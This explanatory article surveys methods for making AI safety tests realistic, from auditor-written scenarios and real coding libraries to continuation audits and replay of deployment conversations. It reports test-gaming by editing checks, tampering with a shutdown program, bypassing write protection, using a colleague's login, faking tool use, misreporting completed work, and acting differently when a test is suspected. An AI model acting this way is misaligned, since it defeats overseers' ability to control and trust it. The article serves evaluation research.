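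The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the generator, it cited unnatural user behaviour less often but still cited harmful situations and implausible escalation. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it also cited harm, but rarely escalation. Harmful content is therefore an unreliable sign of a test, but implausible escalation is a real fault, and better wording for each message doesn't correct it. For example, a simulated applicant might press a little harder for a forged document in every message, whereas a real one might stop to ask about photo sizes.

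Giving the auditor a file of real prompts for inspiration helped even less. Kissane and colleagues found that even the opening messages hardly became more realistic.

### Real surroundings

Kissane and colleagues had more success with coding tests, for which they gave the auditor a searchable library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt. In five scenarios, the target had to fix a bug, but one of the automatic checks on its work was impossible to pass. The user had told the target not to change the checks, so changing them counted as cheating.

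Across 50 audits, the average win rate against real Claude Code sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge called the tests "too clean" much less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. Some of the code closely matched the scenarios, such as a real bug from the plotting package Matplotlib. Less relevant code worked almost as well, but the auditor was more likely to ignore it and invent its own.

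The added realism didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the realistic tests, though the margin of error was wide. The new tests may still not have been realistic enough to make a difference. The judge picked out the test in two of every three pairs, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test or in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that newer models are harder to fool, even with a real coding harness.

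Real files helped much less in a high-stakes scenario. The target, Sonnet 4, learned during its work that a newer model was about to replace it, and it could tamper with the program that would shut it down. With the library alone, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to give the target a long research project instead of a series of small editing tasks raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to that version raised it to 19.3%. Souly and colleagues call the obstacle here task-driven suspicion.

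### Real beginnings

Lim and Neo (2026) went further in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* by starting their tests partway through real coding sessions. They chose 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of people's work with coding agents. A language model picked a natural place to cut each session. From there, an auditor wrote the user's messages and the tool results for up to three exchanges with a new target model.

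The auditor steered each session towards one of three situations:

- The user asked only "how" and "why" questions, so any change to the program's files was unrequested.
- The target's login failed while a colleague's login details were within reach.
- The target needed to edit a file that was write-protected.

With three targets, this produced 900 audits. Lim and Neo measured the realism of 90 of them by comparing each with 30 other real sessions. The continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 when the auditor invented the same situations from scratch.

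The 90 audits came from only ten original sessions, so Lim and Neo treated each session as one observation. Realism fell by 0.012 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.040 to a gain of 0.015. That makes a large loss unlikely for sessions like these, but ten sessions can't represent all coding or other kinds of work.

The judge also read the real beginning and the invented ending together, so a largely genuine transcript should be hard to tell from a real one even if its last few messages are clumsy. The comparison is still relevant because the target also sees the whole conversation, but the temptation always comes in the invented part. In one run, Kimi K3, one of the targets, raised the possibility that the locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism". Remarks expressing uncertain suspicion were rare, appearing in 5 of the 900 audits and 1 of the 100 original sessions.

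DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the continuations and also served as the judge. It gave wholly invented tests a win rate of 0.29, far above the rates recent Claude models give ordinary audits. A more accurate judge might also distinguish the continuations from the originals.

Starting a test from a real session doesn't make the failure rate realistic. The targets got around the write protection in 87 to 94% of sessions, but the auditor had put the locked file there. They used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6%, partly because some never ran a command that would have revealed it. The rates are more useful for comparing models. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing protected files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the protection entirely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13% of sessions. The targets were continuing a history written by Claude, not by themselves,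 and nobody measured whether they noticed.

### Replaying whole conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model without inventing any user messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see whether the test correctly predicted the new model's behaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

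They compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which also come from real users but were selected by OpenAI because they had made models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. The comparison is small, but it shows that real users' prompts can also mislead if the tester picks them for being difficult.

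Replay did less well against the simple forecast that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the true rate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these categories but can't identify them in advance.

Replayed conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of conventional test. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that for real ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

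The largest error shows that real prompts alone don't ensure accurate predictions. Some models use a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model, so that the prompts came from the right period. Any remaining error then had to come from differences between the test software and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

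Replay is harder for agents, because the files and websites they used may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tool results for coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. With these resources, a judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, up from 11.6% without them. The researchers had repeatedly revised the simulator to fool this judge, so another judge might spot more of the simulations. The tasks were ordinary work, which avoids the suspicion that a shutdown scenario raises.

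### What the logs leave out

Few testers can use this method, because companies keep their users' conversations private. Even OpenAI used only part of its traffic, automatically removing identifying information and analysing only conversations from users who allow their data to be used. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If the passport office applied the same rules, it would lose every conversation in which an applicant had uploaded a photo or a scanned form, and the chatbot may fail most often in those conversations.

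Public logs are a weaker substitute. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, their predictions of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is surprisingly good for a log that was two to three years old and came from volunteers. But *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the errors in six categories connected with agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model has completed, were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contained little that resembles a long task.

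Public collections can also have imbalances that are easy to miss. A random draw of 100 eligible SWE-Chat sessions would have included about 31 from a single software project. Lim and Neo therefore took at most four sessions per project, which added variety but changed each project's share of the sample.

Even a million replayed conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Replaying old conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that didn't exist when the conversations took place. OpenAI recommends conventional tests for severe but rare risks, and replay for the range of problems likely to appear in ordinary use.

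### How quickly do prompts age?

Even a representative log goes out of date. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided WildChat's English prompts into 12 consecutive periods covering about a year and compared the periods using MAUVE, the similarity score described earlier. Random samples from the whole log scored 0.96 against each other, while earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54. In a small sample they read, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed formatting instructions.

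The study also reports a "73% average loss", which is a share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality. Seegmiller and Preum trained three small base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on WildChat prompts and ChatGPT's replies. They trained one version of each model on data from one period, group of users or region, and tested it on prompts from another. They compared it with a version trained on data that included the tested period, group or region, and GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better reply. The mismatched version lost 73% of these comparisons, averaged over the three kinds of mismatch.

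| Mismatch | Lost | Won | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Region | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

Time alone had a modest effect. Both models had trained on samples from the early months, and this overlap may have kept the gap small even though the rival had also trained on later samples. Losses were much larger between user groups, even though their prompts were more alike than prompts from different periods, so the distance between two sets of prompts doesn't reliably predict how much the difference will matter. Language may also explain some of the regional gap, since one example from Paris is in French although the study was supposed to include only English prompts.

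These experiments, which involved training small models on old prompts, show that the prompts changed considerably within a year. They don't measure how far a test built from old prompts would misjudge a current chatbot. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was deployed than between successive models. They suggest using the most recent conversations, but note that changes to the system prompt may explain part of the variation.

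### The same prompt in somebody's own account

A prompt copied from a log can also lose the context that shaped the original answer. ChatGPT can remember facts about a user, and Gemini can draw on a user's search history. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 users of each service to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and return the replies. They also sent the prompts directly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without user history.

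When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the replies without a history and 35% of those from users' accounts. Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%. The replies from users' accounts were more varied on all nine requests for recommendations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to personalisation, but a chat website may also add instructions that a direct request lacks, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

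Adding an invented user profile to each prompt made the replies at least as varied as those from real accounts. The replies could still differ from those real users would get, because a model can recommend many different companies without recommending the same ones. Personal context also affected scores on a standard knowledge test. One model's score varied by about 3.7 points across ten simulated users, which was the gap between the first and fifth models on a public ranking.

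With only 13 prompts, the study can't show how common such differences are. Four of them were benchmark questions that the researchers chose because the models' answers already varied. The results matter most for chatbots that remember their users. A test of the passport office's chatbot loses no personal history if the chatbot starts every conversation afresh, but if it can see an applicant's file, the test needs realistic files as well as realistic messages.

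### Combining synthetic and organic prompts

A test can use generated and real prompts for different purposes. The passport office could generate 2,000 prompts to cover every country, every page of its website and rare cases such as a child travelling with one parent. It could also draw 200 messages at random from the previous month, with the applicants' permission, and replace names and passport numbers with invented ones in the same format. The office must not use those 200 messages as seeds for the generator, because it would then partly be comparing the generator with its own source material.

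The synthetic and organic results should stay separate. Suppose the chatbot fails on 4% of the synthetic prompts and 15% of the organic ones. Because there are ten times as many synthetic prompts, the pooled failure rate is 5%, which describes neither set. The organic rate, 15% give or take about 5 points, is the better estimate of how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use. The synthetic results can show which countries or pages it fails on more often.

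The office will learn little about rare cases from the organic sample, since 200 messages probably won't include even one about a child travelling with one parent. It would have to rely on synthetic prompts for such cases, and should report the result as a failure rate for that situation, not for the whole service.

The office should then check whether both sets support the same decision. If it is choosing between two chatbots, it can run both on all the prompts and see whether the same one does better on each set. With 200 organic messages, the answer may be unclear. Suppose that on 30 of them one chatbot fails and the other succeeds, and that the first chatbot succeeds on 20 of those 30. Two equally good chatbots would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

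Very different tests can rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often a judge found any misbehaviour in their replies to WildChat prompts. The ranking matched one from Petri's synthetic audits on 53 of 55 pairs of models, a Kendall's tau of about 0.93. They suggest that both tests may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts, rather than the severe misbehaviour that Petri is designed to find. The models ranged from older to newer, so an office choosing between two recent chatbots can't count on the same agreement.

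If the two sets disagree, the office can first reweight the synthetic results to match the proportions in the organic sample. If they still disagree, the cause is probably in the wording or the surroundings, and staff should read the organic messages on which the chatbot failed. If the chatbot failed because a message lacked some detail, for example, staff can add a group of synthetic prompts that omit it.

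Before launch, the office should write down the failure rate it expects. A month later, it can score a fresh random sample of messages in the same way, as Williams and colleagues do after each release. That sample shows how accurate the forecast was, and it can replace the old organic set in the next test.
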